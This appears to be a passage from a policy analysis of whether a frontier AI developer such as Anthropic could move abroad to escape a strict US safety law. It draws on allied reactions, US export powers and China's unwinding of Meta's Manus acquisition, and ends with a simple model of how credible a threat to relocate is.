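After June 2026, American allies had reason to want a frontier developer of their own. Two days after Lutnick's letter, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Ireland that it was "never a good idea to have one option." Fortune's *Canadian PM warns US restrictions on Anthropic show danger* (2026) reports that he blamed nobody, but said Canada would be at fault if it did not learn from the situation and diversify. He was talking about where Canada gets its AI, and did not invite Anthropic to move.

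Austria reportedly went further and urged the EU to look at attracting Anthropic to expand its presence in Europe. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) says Austria's case rested on legal predictability. The AI Act, which critics had expected to drive developers away, had become part of Europe's offer. Cambridge's settled rules had similarly attracted Biogen.

Toma doubts that Europe could protect a company that agreed to move there. Its offices, employees and legal headquarters could all be in Vienna and it would still rely on American chips and cloud services, and a government can influence a company by controlling just one critical part of its supply chain. American companies supply about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. A larger European office would be an expansion, like OpenAI's in Dublin, and would not require Anthropic to leave the United States.

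A host country would have to withstand American pressure. Redwood Research notes that the United States has threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and has forced European companies to comply with its sanctions on Iran. The United States could also limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular services instead of punishing the host country. An ally would have to want the company very much to accept such a dispute, particularly if its own businesses depended on American AI.

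#### A president who would let the company go

The president holds most of the powers to block a departure, but a strict federal safety law would come from Congress. A president who thought the law was a mistake could decline to stop a company from leaving to escape it, or might cite the company's threat to leave as a reason for repeal.

The Trump administration has been relaxed about some exports. In January 2026 it began considering licences for certain advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Redwood Research gives three reasons to think the administration would treat a departing developer more harshly. Chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, they spread reliance on American technology, and the government can stop them later, whereas it would struggle to bring a company back.

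The June letter supports this view, since it came from an administration that had promised to keep out of developers' way. An executive order earlier that month had praised "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on them, according to Just Security. Some people suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. If so, the letter is weaker evidence of how the government would treat a developer it liked. But the administration clearly did not want a company it distrusted to share its models freely with foreigners, and it would presumably have liked a move abroad even less.

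### Manus

China has already intervened against an AI company that moved abroad, but only after the company had sold itself to an American one. The company, Manus, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and dismantled its Chinese operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that it laid off staff in China.

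Safety rules do not appear to have caused the move. O'Melveny says Chinese technology companies use such moves to cope with conflicting Chinese and American restrictions. An AI company that stays in China has little access to American investors or chips.

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

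On 27 April the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw Meta's acquisition, according to a one-line statement quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). O'Melveny says this was the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no legal entity, apparently to prevent the company from arguing that its owner was now Singaporean.

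Meta complied. By August, Beijing was planning to lift the travel ban, and Xiao told employees he expected to return soon to Singapore, where Manus still had its headquarters (RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times). By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). The next month, its parent raised more than $500 million from investors that included Tencent (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)).

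China did not prevent Manus from relocating, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that an AI company cannot leave. The small developer moved its core team in a few months and apparently kept its base in Singapore. China instead undid the company's sale to an American owner. Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). That arrangement might have brought more of the business back under Chinese control.

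The case shows that a government can reach a company after it has moved. China's strongest hold seems to have been over people, since the two founders travelled to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them. The American powers that Redwood Research describes apply to goods and transactions, so they would not keep a founder in the country.

Manus's success in reaching Singapore is weak evidence about whether Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same, because Manus had neither a frontier model nor a large stock of chips to get across a border. A large developer would attract attention long before it had moved, and its dependence on chips would give the government another way to stop it. But it would also have more lawyers, more money and perhaps a powerful host government on its side.

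### What a threat to leave is worth

A company that tries to leave and fails may be worse off than if it had stayed. The government might freeze its transfers, prosecute its executives and cancel its contracts. Suppose the company would gain G if it got out and lose F if it were blocked, and that its probability of getting out is q. It should try only if qG is greater than (1 − q)F, or equivalently if q is greater than F/(F + G).

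If G were $10 billion and F were $40 billion, both invented figures, the company would need a better than 80 percent chance of success to justify moving. A government could therefore deter it without being certain to act. If the company thought there was a one-in-four chance that the president would block the move, it would do better to stay. Legislators can largely discount a threat to move the whole company, even from executives who sincerely want to go.

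For a new data centre in Norway, F is close to zero because the developer takes almost no risk of punishment. The threat to build elsewhere is therefore more credible than the threat to leave. Export controls do little to counter it unless the government is willing to restrict shipments of new chips to friendly countries, which would hurt American chipmakers and cloud companies, including many that did not object to the safety law.

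Blocking a departure can also affect founders who have not yet chosen a country. After the Manus order, Fortune (2026) suggested that Chinese founders might start their companies in Singapore or the United States, since moving later would invite scrutiny from Beijing. The NDRC has much less basis for intervening if a company has never had an office or employees in China. American founders have more reason to start at home, because the investors and chips are there, but if a president stopped a frontier developer from leaving, they would have a reason to consider starting abroad.
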